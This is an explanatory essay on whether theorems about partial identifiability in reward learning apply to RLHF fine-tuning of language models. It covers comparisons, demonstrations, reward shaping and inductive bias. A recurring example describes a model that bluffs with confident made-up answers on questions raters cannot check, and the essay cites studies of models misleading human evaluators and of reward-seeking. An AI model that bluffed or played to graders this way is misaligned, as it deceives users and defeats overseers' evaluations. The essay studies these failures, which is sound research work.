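# Do infinite-data theorems about inferring rewards apply to the fine-tuning of language models?

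## What it means for training data to leave a model's target undetermined

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings or behaviour. Researchers use it because many goals are hard to write down. A programmer can write a rule that scores a finished game of chess, but nobody has managed to write one that scores how helpful an answer is, so researchers collect human judgements and fit a scoring function to them.

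The data used to infer a reward function may not determine it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much remains undetermined for several common kinds of data. They found that more than one reward function can fit everything observed, even with unlimited data. Companies now train chatbots with methods from reward learning. Some researchers take the theorems as a warning about what those chatbots learn, while others think the theorems describe a different kind of learner.

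### Rewards, policies and post-training

A reward function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to find a policy. A program tries actions, receives the numbers and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

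Inferring a reward is more ambitious than imitation. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that an imitator copies behaviour, whereas an inverse method learns a reward whose maximisation would reproduce that behaviour. A program watching a driver could copy the braking at crossings, or it could infer that hitting a pedestrian carries a large penalty. If the inference is right, the program can also use it on a road without crossings.

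A language model is a policy. In Sun and van der Schaar's description, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word-piece, which is then added to the text. This supplies every part of a standard decision problem except the reward, which somebody has to construct from data. A coarser description is enough for one question and one answer. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole exchange as a single choice, with the prompt as the situation and the complete response as the action. Specialists call this a contextual bandit. It leaves out long conversations and multi-step tasks, where one response affects what comes later.

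Post-training is all the training that happens after a language model has learned to predict text. It includes imitation of sample answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people compare responses from the model. Second, a separate network, the reward model, is trained on those comparisons to predict which response a rater will prefer. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its original behavior.

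The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change them. Comparisons therefore cannot fully determine the reward function, but this particular ambiguity is harmless because the best response stays the same.

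In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model. Other methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, although one can still compute a reward from the resulting probabilities. In either case, the finished chatbot is the policy, and it usually contains no separate component that holds a reward.

### Two curves through the same points

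Suppose an instrument reads 0, 1 and 2 at the positions x = 0, 1 and 2. The line y = x passes through all three points. So does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added product is zero at each of them. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. Further readings at the original positions would not distinguish the two, however many were taken, but an accurate reading at x = 3 would rule out at least one of them.

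Statisticians call a quantity identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. It is partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a known set of alternatives. An unlimited number of readings can still lack variety. In this example, readings can occur only at positions 0, 1 and 2, however long the instrument runs. Mathematicians call this set of positions the support.

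Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues formalize this by writing f(R) for the data that a reward function R would generate and g(R) for what someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. If R* is the true reward, a learner with unlimited data may end up with any R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). That is good enough if every such R′ also satisfies g(R′) = g(R*). Similarly, an engineer who needs only the value at x = 1 can use either curve, but one who needs the value at x = 3 can't tell which curve to use.

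A program that always fits the simplest polynomial it can will return the straight line every time it is given these readings. Other curves fit the readings too, so the choice of the line comes from the program's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution among those that fit. If the true function is the bent curve, every run will be off by 6 at x = 3, and the agreement between runs won't reveal the error. If the true function is the line, the same bias gets the right answer from three readings. Inductive bias is not a defect in itself, because a learner without it could make no prediction for x = 3.

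For a language model, the bias comes from the architecture, the optimiser and, in large part, pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models inherit value biases from the pretrained models they start from, and notes that there is many orders of magnitude more pretraining text than preference data. Enough preference data narrowed the gaps between reward models with different starting points, so the bias is strong but can be reduced, at least on questions the comparisons provide information about.

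### A model that can admit ignorance or bluff

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, despite being told to answer only if it knew. The dates were in July, June and January, and all were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

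Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of such answers partly to grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so guessing never lowers the expected score. They imagine a Model A that signals uncertainty correctly and a similar Model B that always guesses when unsure. Model B gets the higher score. Model B's guesses can be called bluffs, where "bluff" means a definite, confident answer given without grounds and doesn't imply a motive.

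A response can be judged by goodness, which is whether the developers would want it if they were fully informed and had reflected on it, or by approval, which is whether the rater or automatic grader scores it highly. Casper and colleagues point out that RLHF trains the reward model on approval, so a language model can exploit the difference.

The two standards give different scores in the following invented example. Goodness is +1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer, so a guess with probability p of being right is worth 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below 1/2. The rater scores the same way on questions they can check, but on the rest they give +1 to any confident and plausible answer and 0 to an admission of ignorance. Two policies know the same facts. When they lack an answer, the candid policy always admits it, while the bluffing policy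 admits it only on checkable questions and makes up an answer on the others.

If training contains only checkable questions, the two policies give the same responses and earn the same scores. Goodness and approval agree throughout training, and the data do not favour candour over bluffing. This result depends on the deduction for wrong answers, because under the one-or-zero grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, a bluff loses no points even when the grader catches it.

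Once training includes questions that the rater cannot check, the data resolve the ambiguity in favour of the wrong policy. Bluffing on such a question earns 1 and admitting ignorance earns 0, so the data favour the bluffing policy, and more data favour it more strongly. This is misspecification, a mismatch between how the learner assumes the data were produced and how they were actually produced. The learner assumes that people rewarded good answers, but they rewarded answers that looked good.

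Real raters miss things in this way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF on question answering and programming. After RLHF, human approval rose but correctness did not necessarily improve, and evaluators accepted a substantially larger share of the wrong outputs. Wrong outputs from models trained on a better reward misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward were responsible.

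A rater would also have little success spotting bluffs by their tone. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging carried some information, but it is a weak basis for sorting guesses from knowledge. When the same study tested models on questions that lacked a crucial piece of context, 27 of the 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. These figures do not show that rater approval caused models to answer this way.

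### Three questions with separate answers

"The data leave the target undetermined" can mean several things, which are often confused. It can be a claim about identification, which concerns whether unlimited data of the given kind would rule out all but one candidate target. It can be about agreement, which concerns whether actual training runs, on finite data, end up with the same candidate. Or it can be about correctness, which concerns whether the candidate they end up with is the one the developers wanted.

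The bluffing example can produce quite different combinations of answers.

| Questions in training | Learner's bias | Would unlimited data settle it? | Do runs agree? | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable only | Strong, towards definite answers wherever training has not penalised them | No | Yes | No, every run bluffs |
| Checkable only | Strong, towards one rule for all questions | No | Yes | Yes, every run is candid |
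| Checkable only | Weak | No | No | In some runs |
| Both kinds, and the rater approves of bluffs | Any that enough data can overcome | Yes, in favour of approval | Yes, with enough data | No |
| Both kinds, with experts looking up every answer, but few hard questions in the sample | Weak | Yes, in favour of goodness | No | In some runs |

Suppose a learner with a strong bias towards definite answers is trained only on checkable questions. The data don't determine how it should answer other questions, but because of the bias, every run produces the bluffing policy. A laboratory that compared repeated runs would find them perfectly consistent and might be reassured. A bias towards a single rule for all questions would produce the right policy just as consistently, since candour doesn't require distinguishing between checkable and uncheckable questions.

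Variation between runs doesn't prove an identification problem either. If experts look up every answer, unlimited data would expose every bluff. But a real sample of ten thousand comparisons might include only three that bear on the hard questions, and runs with different random seeds could then produce different models. More data would reduce that variation, but adding more questions whose answers can be checked would not resolve the ambiguity in the first three cases.

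Practical underdetermination, as the term is used here, means that training runs fit the same data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. It is common, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented it in computer vision, medical imaging, natural language processing and genomics, where training procedures returned predictors that performed equally well on held-out test data but very differently in deployment.

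Training data can also leave reward models undetermined. In *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues found that reward models that performed alike on familiar data could give very different rewards to the outputs of a policy trained against them. The resulting policies differed too, and the random seed used in pretraining (the number that sets the starting point) strongly influenced these differences. If a team fine-tunes one pretrained model ten times, all ten runs share a pretraining seed, so they may agree because of that seed rather than the preference data.

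*Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) makes a similar point about language models as a whole. Two models with zero or nearly zero divergence between their probability distributions, and so equivalent test loss, can behave in markedly different ways, for instance in how they extend a rule to unfamiliar cases. Exact equality on the data is a failure of identification, but enough data could in principle detect a tiny difference.

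Correct outputs don't show that a model has learned the intended target. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two well-known cases of right outputs for wrong reasons: a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. They study reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model does exactly what a well-intentioned one would do, so training has nothing to penalise.

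The bluffing policy need not be reward-seeking. A habit of giving definite answers to obscure questions would produce the same responses, even if the network had no representation of a rater. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" only for models that represent the grader and condition their behaviour on it. So "it learned approval" can describe at least two mechanisms, which may produce different responses when the rater changes.

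### The dispute over fine-tuning

The case for taking the theorems as a warning starts with the reward model. Casper and colleagues argue that a fundamental limitation of RLHF is that reward models can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data, and they cite the infinite-data result of Skalse and colleagues in support. The theorems fit this case closely because a reward model learns to infer a score from comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar widen the claim by classing both RLHF and the methods that skip the separate reward model as forms of inverse reinforcement learning, since they all infer underlying preferences from human feedback.

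Patel and colleagues apply the same idea to finished chatbots. They collect responses from a model before and after RLHF, treat the later responses as the preferred ones, and try to reconstruct the reward behind the change. Many rewards fit these preferences, so an outside auditor can't tell which one was used. The same ambiguity may not have existed during training, because the developers had the reward model's actual scores.

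Critics reply that the theorems concern a different learner. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward works on a network mechanically and "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", so a trained model need not value reward at all. If so, the model may not contain any of the reward functions consistent with the data. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that the problem definition of alignment "does not involve rewards at all", and recasts the task as learning a target distribution over responses from pairwise preferences. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that a bad solution is not likely just because many bad solutions fit the data. The same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, but they often generalise well.

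These objections seriously weaken any argument that goes directly from "many rewards fit" to "the model has probably learned a bad one". They do less to weaken the claim that the data is ambiguous. The candid and bluffing policies match on every checkable question and differ elsewhere. One can describe both without mentioning a reward, so they are just as hard to tell apart in a theory without rewards.

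*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay defending this kind of theory, responds to the complaint that reinforcement learning looks outdated next to language models. It argues that the theory concerns the problem setting, not any particular algorithm. That is a fair reply about identification, since what the data rule out does not depend on the learner. It settles little about agreement and correctness, which depend heavily on the learner's bias. The essay grants that the programme does not help with inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its training was meant to instil.

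Finite data don't remove the ambiguity, because every candidate that fits unlimited data also fits any finite part of them. But a developer may combine sample answers, comparisons and automatic checks in post-training. Skalse and colleagues note that different sources can supply complementary information and remove some of the ambiguity that each would leave on its own. The ambiguity proved for comparisons alone can therefore be greater than the ambiguity that remains when sources are combined. In the bluffing example, a few hundred sample answers that admit ignorance on questions no rater could check would be enough to distinguish the candid policy from the bluffing one.

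## What unlimited comparisons and demonstrations reveal about a reward

Skalse and colleagues group reward functions to describe how much a kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if they would generate identical data, so that f(R₁) = f(R₂). They call this grouping the invariance partition of the data source. With unlimited data, a learner can find the right group but can't tell which reward in it produced the data.

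An application, written g(R) as before, tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The guarantee fails if even one pair breaks this rule. For example, a diner who always orders soup from a menu of soup, fish and pasta might score the three dishes 5, 2 and 1, or 5, 1 and 2. A waiter can use either set of scores to decide what to bring tonight. But if the kitchen runs out of soup, the best remaining dish is fish under the first set and pasta under the second.

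### Moving reward from one step to another

In a task with several steps, a reward function assigns a number to each transition from one state s (the situation) to the next state s′ through an action a. The return is the sum of the rewards over the sequence, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two.

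In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that one can change the rewards in a particular way without changing which policies are best. The method, potential shaping, assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for any state that ends the task. The new reward is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Entering a state with a high potential adds to the reward, and leaving it subtracts from the reward. Over a whole sequence these changes cancel, except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The values of all courses of action from s₀ therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

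Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination for a reward of 1, or go through a midpoint for a reward of 0 on the first leg and 1 on the second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 1 and the detour 0.9. Adding a potential of 10 at the midpoint changes the first leg's reward to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the second's to 1 − 10 = −9, but the detour is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9. A traveller with this discount factor would therefore behave the same way under both sets of rewards.

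Skalse and colleagues identified another change to the reward that does not affect behaviour, which they call S′-redistribution. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, a reward of 1 for reaching either state has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. The traveller chooses before knowing the outcome, so only the average affects the choice.

### What demonstrations leave open

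Inverse reinforcement learning faced the problem from the start that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. They called the size of this set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested heuristics for choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from suboptimal ones, but the observed policy is also optimal under the other rewards in the set.

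How much a demonstration reveals depends on how the demonstrator makes choices. A perfect demonstrator reveals which actions are best in each state, but not how much better they are. Such a demonstrator would pick action A over action B whether B was worse by 0.1 or by 100. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited demonstrations of this kind cannot distinguish between rewards that have the same best actions.

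Imperfect demonstrators reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes takes inferior actions, but less often the worse they are. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is zero for the best action and negative for the rest, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. If β = 1 and the demonstrator picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, the difference in value is 1. An entropy-regularised demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for random choices. For both types, Skalse and colleagues found that unlimited demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

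Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had already found a formula for the entropy-regularised case, with rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Let π be the observed policy, λ the weight on randomness and T(s′|s, a) the probability of reaching s′. The rewards that would produce π are

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

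where the sum runs over the possible next states and v can be any function of the state. Whichever v one picks becomes the value of each state, meaning the total that the demonstrator can expect from there on, including the bonus for randomness.

Counting unknowns helps explain this result. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. That leaves 10 unknowns, one for each state. An action may be attractive because its immediate reward is high or because it leads to high rewards later, and the demonstrator's choices don't show which.

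A learner usually sees recorded sequences of states and actions. The reward in states that nobody could reach can take any value without changing these data. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of freedom "masking". Perfect demonstrators also avoid many states they could have visited, and the reward there can vary almost freely, as long as it doesn't make going there worthwhile.

### Why noisy comparisons can beat perfect ones

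In another common setup, a rater sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Skalse and colleagues first assume that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, with each piece's return as its score. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the learner knows the exact probability of each choice and can work out the difference in return between the two pieces.

If the rater compares fragments of any length, including single steps and empty fragments, the comparisons determine the reward of every transition except impossible ones. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing a single step with it gives that step's reward. Comparisons between complete sequences leave more of the reward undetermined. They don't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, provided that all starting states have the same potential, and they don't constrain the rewards of transitions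 that no sequence can reach.

A rater who never makes a mistake provides less information than a noisy one. Suppose an error-free rater ranks three outcomes whose true values are 0, 1 and some larger number C. A policy must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two. The coin toss is worth C/2 on average, so it is the better choice only if C is above 2, but the ranking is the same either way. A noisy rater's choices would show which option is better, because such a rater picks the best outcome over the middle one more often when C is larger.

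| Unlimited data | What stays open | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations covering every state and every best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policies | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
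| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Potential shaping with equal starting potentials, and rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more | Not always |

The results for noisy comparisons hold only if raters make mistakes exactly as the model assumes. Skalse and colleagues point out that with many other kinds of noise, comparisons would not reveal the size of the differences in reward. A real dataset may also contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, which is too few to measure the probability of a choice directly.

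### When the environment changes

According to the table, most of these data sources are good enough if the learned reward is used only in the environment it came from. But people often want to use an inferred reward elsewhere, and the traveller example shows how this can fail. Suppose the learner studied travellers with a discount factor of 0.9 and now has to plan for one with 0.8. Under the original reward, the direct route is still worth 1 and the detour falls to 0.8. Under the shaped reward, the detour is worth 9 − 0.8 × 9 = 1.8, so the planner wrongly chooses the detour.

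A smaller change in the discount factor, from 0.9 to 0.89, can also reverse the choice, because a potential of 100 at the midpoint then raises the value of the detour by 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the data can't distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping, they can't guarantee the right optimal policy under any other discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The paper also measures how different two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how they rank policies. For any policy the learner observes, some of the rewards that fit it are as far apart as the scale allows.

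Changes in the dynamics, the rules that decide which state follows an action, cause similar trouble. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it ends up going straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Consider two rewards that fit their description:

- The first pays 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any move with a leftward one.
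- The second pays −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left.

Moves straight up or down earn nothing under either reward. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. The averages for the other three directions also match, so the rewards can't be told apart from demonstrations on this grid. If the ground dries and the agent always goes where it intends, going right is best under the first reward and going left is best under the second.

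These are worst-case statements that allow any reward function. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the allowed rewards can remove some of the problem. If a reward may depend only on the state and the action, the two rewards on the grid are ruled out, since both depend on where the agent lands. The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

Observing demonstrators in more than one environment can also help a learner infer their reward. Cao and colleagues proved that a learner can identify a reward up to a constant from two entropy-regularised demonstrators who share it, if their discount factors or dynamics differ in a suitable way. A reward that moves value between steps may fit one demonstrator perfectly but not the other. However, the theorem assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly, and Cao and colleagues warned that small errors in estimating the policies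 could matter a great deal.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which such errors are disastrous. The example has two states, with a true reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in one state has a very slight effect. The exact condition for identifying the reward holds for any nonzero effect. Yet the negative of the true reward fits the expert in the first environment perfectly and the expert in the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions have a large effect, the best policy for this reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the optimum under the true reward.

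If we knew both policies exactly, the slight preference in the second expert's choices would rule out the reversed reward. In a finite sample, sampling error can hide that preference. A yes-or-no identifiability condition is therefore too weak for practical use, because it can hold even when the difference in behavior that provides the evidence is too small to detect.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the condition with a measure of how different the two environments are. Each environment has its own set of potential-shaping changes that don't affect behaviour there, and the measure is an angle θ between the two sets. If θ is small, some changes that have no effect on behaviour in one environment have little effect in the other. The bound on the loss after transfer is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. In a simulated grid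 with a north wind for one expert and an east wind for the other, stronger winds increased the angle. The learned rewards then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with the controls switched around.

They also proved that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to sufficiently similar dynamics with limited loss. Skalse and Abate found that an arbitrarily small change could be ruinous, but they made different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and don't let them depend on the next state, which rules out the enormous potentials and the trick on the slippery grid. Their guarantees can still require very accurate data, because the constants in the bounds tend to be large.

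### Comparing single answers to a prompt

Most of these complications disappear when a language model gives one answer to one prompt, because there are no later steps to discount and no uncertain next states among which to redistribute reward. The Bradley–Terry formula is then enough to work out what unlimited comparisons determine about the reward. The transfer theorems could matter for a model that works through a long task with tools, particularly if the tools behave differently after training.

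Let p be the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for the prompt x. Rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Unlimited comparisons determine p, and therefore the difference in score between the two responses. If the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses, they determine all the score differences for that prompt. Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to x leaves these differences unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine c(x). The constant can be different for each prompt because raters only compare responses to the same prompt.

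This leftover constant is a simple form of potential shaping. The exchange ends after one response, and the final state has zero potential, so the shaping formula reduces to subtracting the prompt's potential, Φ(x), from the score of every response to it. This doesn't change which response scores highest, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for an application that needs only the best response to each prompt, provided that the comparisons cover the prompts and responses that will occur in use.

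The size of the score differences depends on a fixed amount of noise in the raters' choices. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that estimate both a score for each response and the spread of opinions about it. Multiplying all the scores and spreads in such a model by the same positive number doesn't change any choice probability. Fang and colleagues proved that two extra labels per response, recording whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality, are enough to determine both the score and the spread. Without those labels the scale is unknown, but the order of the scores is the same at every scale. Doubling the scores could still affect training, because a fixed penalty for drifting from the original model would then be smaller relative to the scores.

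### Numbers for the bluffing example

Simpler scores make the bluffing example from the previous section easier to analyse. Consider only questions that the model can't answer, where it must either admit this or bluff. An honest admission has a goodness of 1 and a bluff has a goodness of 0, whatever the question. Their approval scores are the same as their goodness scores when the rater can check the answer, and are swapped when the rater can't. Raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so they prefer a response that scores 1 point higher with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

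| Type of prompt | Chance of preferring honesty if raters followed goodness | Chance of preferring honesty if raters followed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Uncheckable | 0.73 | 0.27 |

If all the comparisons come from checkable prompts, goodness and approval are in the same group of the invariance partition. Rewards that give a bluff on an uncheckable prompt 50 points, or −50, are also in that group. This is another case of masking, because the comparisons contain no information about uncheckable prompts. A chatbot that will receive only checkable questions can use any of these rewards. For a chatbot that will receive both kinds, f gives the same result for goodness and approval but g does not, so the condition for tolerating the ambiguity fails.

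However many checkable prompts the data contain, the reward model's inductive bias decides how it scores the uncheckable ones.

When uncheckable prompts are added to the data, the same raters prefer the bluff on those prompts 73% of the time. Unlimited comparisons therefore identify approval, up to the harmless constant for each prompt, and contradict goodness, which predicts 27%. Changing the constant can't make goodness fit, because it shifts both responses' scores equally, and the difference between them would have to be reversed.

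It wouldn't take unlimited data to reach this conclusion. Each time a rater picks the bluff on an uncheckable prompt, the odds in favour of approval over goodness grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and they shrink by the same factor when a rater picks honesty. In a typical set of 100 comparisons, raters would pick the bluff 73 times and honesty 27 times, which would multiply the odds by e⁴⁶, or about 10²⁰.

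Skalse and Abate study this kind of misspecification for demonstrations and find that some versions of it are harmless. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour can still recover the right optimal policies from a demonstrator who isn't Boltzmann-rational, as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. Something similar holds for comparisons. If careless raters preferred honesty 60% of the time instead of 73%, the learner would estimate the difference in score at about 0.4 instead of 1, but it would still score honesty higher. In the bluffing example, the raters' errors lead them to prefer the wrong answer more often than not, so the learner gets both the order and the size of the difference wrong.

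The theory therefore implies that the danger for single-turn preferences comes from limited support and misspecification, not from reward shaping. Either the comparisons leave out prompts that will matter later, or they include those prompts but the raters prefer the wrong responses. Collecting more labels from the same raters fixes neither problem, and in the second case it makes the learner more confident in the wrong target.

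Labels from better-informed people would add a different kind of evidence, but mixing them in may not be enough. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 comparisons from ordinary labellers, who can't check the answers, with 100 from experts who look them up and prefer the honest response 73% of the time. The honest response would still be preferred in only about 31% of the combined comparisons. Unless the expert labels were marked as such, the learned reward would still favour the bluff.

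## The proof that inductive bias does not remove ambiguity

Skalse and Abate prove in an appendix that taking inductive bias into account makes no difference to which ambiguities an application tolerates. Their proof answers the objection to the ambiguity theorems that real learners don't choose at random among the rewards that fit, so a good bias might lead them to the right one. The proof is short and correct, but it relies on a very demanding definition of success.

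### The theorem and its proof

Definition 75 in the appendix treats an inductive bias as a rule, written I, for choosing a reward. Given any possible data x, the rule returns one reward, I(x), which must fit the data exactly, so that f(I(x)) = x. Definition 76 then sets the standard for success. If R* is the true reward, the learner sees the data f(R*) and ends up with the reward I(f(R*)). An application g tolerates the ambiguity of f with the bias I if

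g(I(f(R*))) = g(R*) for every possible true reward R*.

According to Theorem 77, this holds if and only if any two rewards that generate the same data also give the same result in use. This is the condition from the previous section, and it does not involve inductive bias. Changing the bias therefore cannot fix an application that fails the condition or break one that meets it.

One half of the proof assumes that rewards that produce the same data always give the same result in use. The inductive bias selects a reward that fits the data, so using that reward gives the same result as using the true reward.

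For the other half, suppose that a bias succeeds for every possible true reward, and let R₁ and R₂ be two rewards that generate the same data. The learner gets the same data whether R₁ or R₂ is the true reward, so it chooses the same reward either way. Because the bias succeeds in both cases, the chosen reward gives the same result in use as R₁ and the same result as R₂. R₁ and R₂ therefore give the same result as each other. So if two rewards generate the same data but give different results in use, any bias fails for at least one of them.

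A doctor faces a similar problem when two illnesses cause identical symptoms but need different treatments. However wisely the doctor chooses a fixed rule for treating those symptoms, patients with one of the illnesses will get the wrong treatment.

### Success in every possible world

Now suppose that one of the two illnesses has never occurred in the doctor's country. Always treating for the other illness will work for every patient who comes in, but this rule would still fail a test like Definition 76, which also counts hypothetical patients with the absent illness.

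The bluffing example has the same structure. Goodness and approval fit the comparisons on checkable prompts equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on an inductive bias.

| Reward that the bias selects | If developers want honesty on uncheckable questions | If developers want bluffs on uncheckable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness, which favours honesty | Right | Wrong |
| Approval, which favours bluffs | Wrong | Right |

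Each row contains a failure, so neither bias meets the definition. But the developers in the example want honesty, and a bias towards goodness would give them what they want every time. It would fail only for developers who want something else. Theorem 77 rules out a learner that could serve both kinds of developer from the same comparisons, but it doesn't follow that a learner will fail the developers who actually exist.

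The theorem could still matter in practice, because real developers want different things and checkable questions may not reveal the differences. One company might want a chatbot to admit ignorance whenever it lacks an answer, while another might want its best guess, clearly labelled as a guess. If both companies collected comparisons only on questions that the model could answer, they could get the same data. The same learner would then give them the same chatbot, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

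Theorem 79 extends the result to misspecification by proving that the same kinds of misspecification are harmless under every inductive bias. In practice, an inductive bias can fail to correct harmful misspecification. When raters prefer bluffs on prompts they can't check, every reward that fits their comparisons scores the bluff higher on those prompts. Definition 75 lets a bias choose only among rewards that fit, so even a learner with a strong bias towards honesty could not choose a reward that favours the honest answer there.

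Real training is less strict than the definition, because developers often stop training a network before it fits its data exactly, or penalise it for moving far from its pretrained state. A bias towards honesty might then survive a modest number of bad comparisons. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as mainly asymptotic, meaning that it concerns unlimited data. A bias has more influence when data are scarce, which helps if the bias is good and the raters are bad, and hurts if the reverse is true.

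### Halving the worst error

Skalse and Abate also consider how far wrong a learned reward can be, using a distance between rewards. A bias can help a little by this measure. Let δ be the greatest distance between two rewards that generate the same data. Any reward the learner chooses must be at least δ/2 from one of these two, because if it were closer than δ/2 to both, they would be less than δ apart. Without any assumption about bias, the worst possible error is δ, and a bias towards the middle of the candidate rewards can at best cut it to δ/2.

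Skalse and Abate conclude that inductive bias matters mainly when δ is small but not zero. In most of the cases they studied, δ is either zero, in which case a bias makes no important difference, or very large. On their scale from 0 to 1, a δ of 1 would mean a worst-case error of at least 0.5.

The bound applies to the worst-case error, which can be much larger than the actual error. A learner that always chooses the honest reward may have a worst-case error of δ, the largest possible, but its actual error is zero if honesty is what the developers want.

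A developer who doesn't trust the bias could instead minimize the worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one, without estimating the loss if it isn't. They propose calculating the largest loss each available choice could cause under any reward that fits, then picking the choice for which that loss is smallest.

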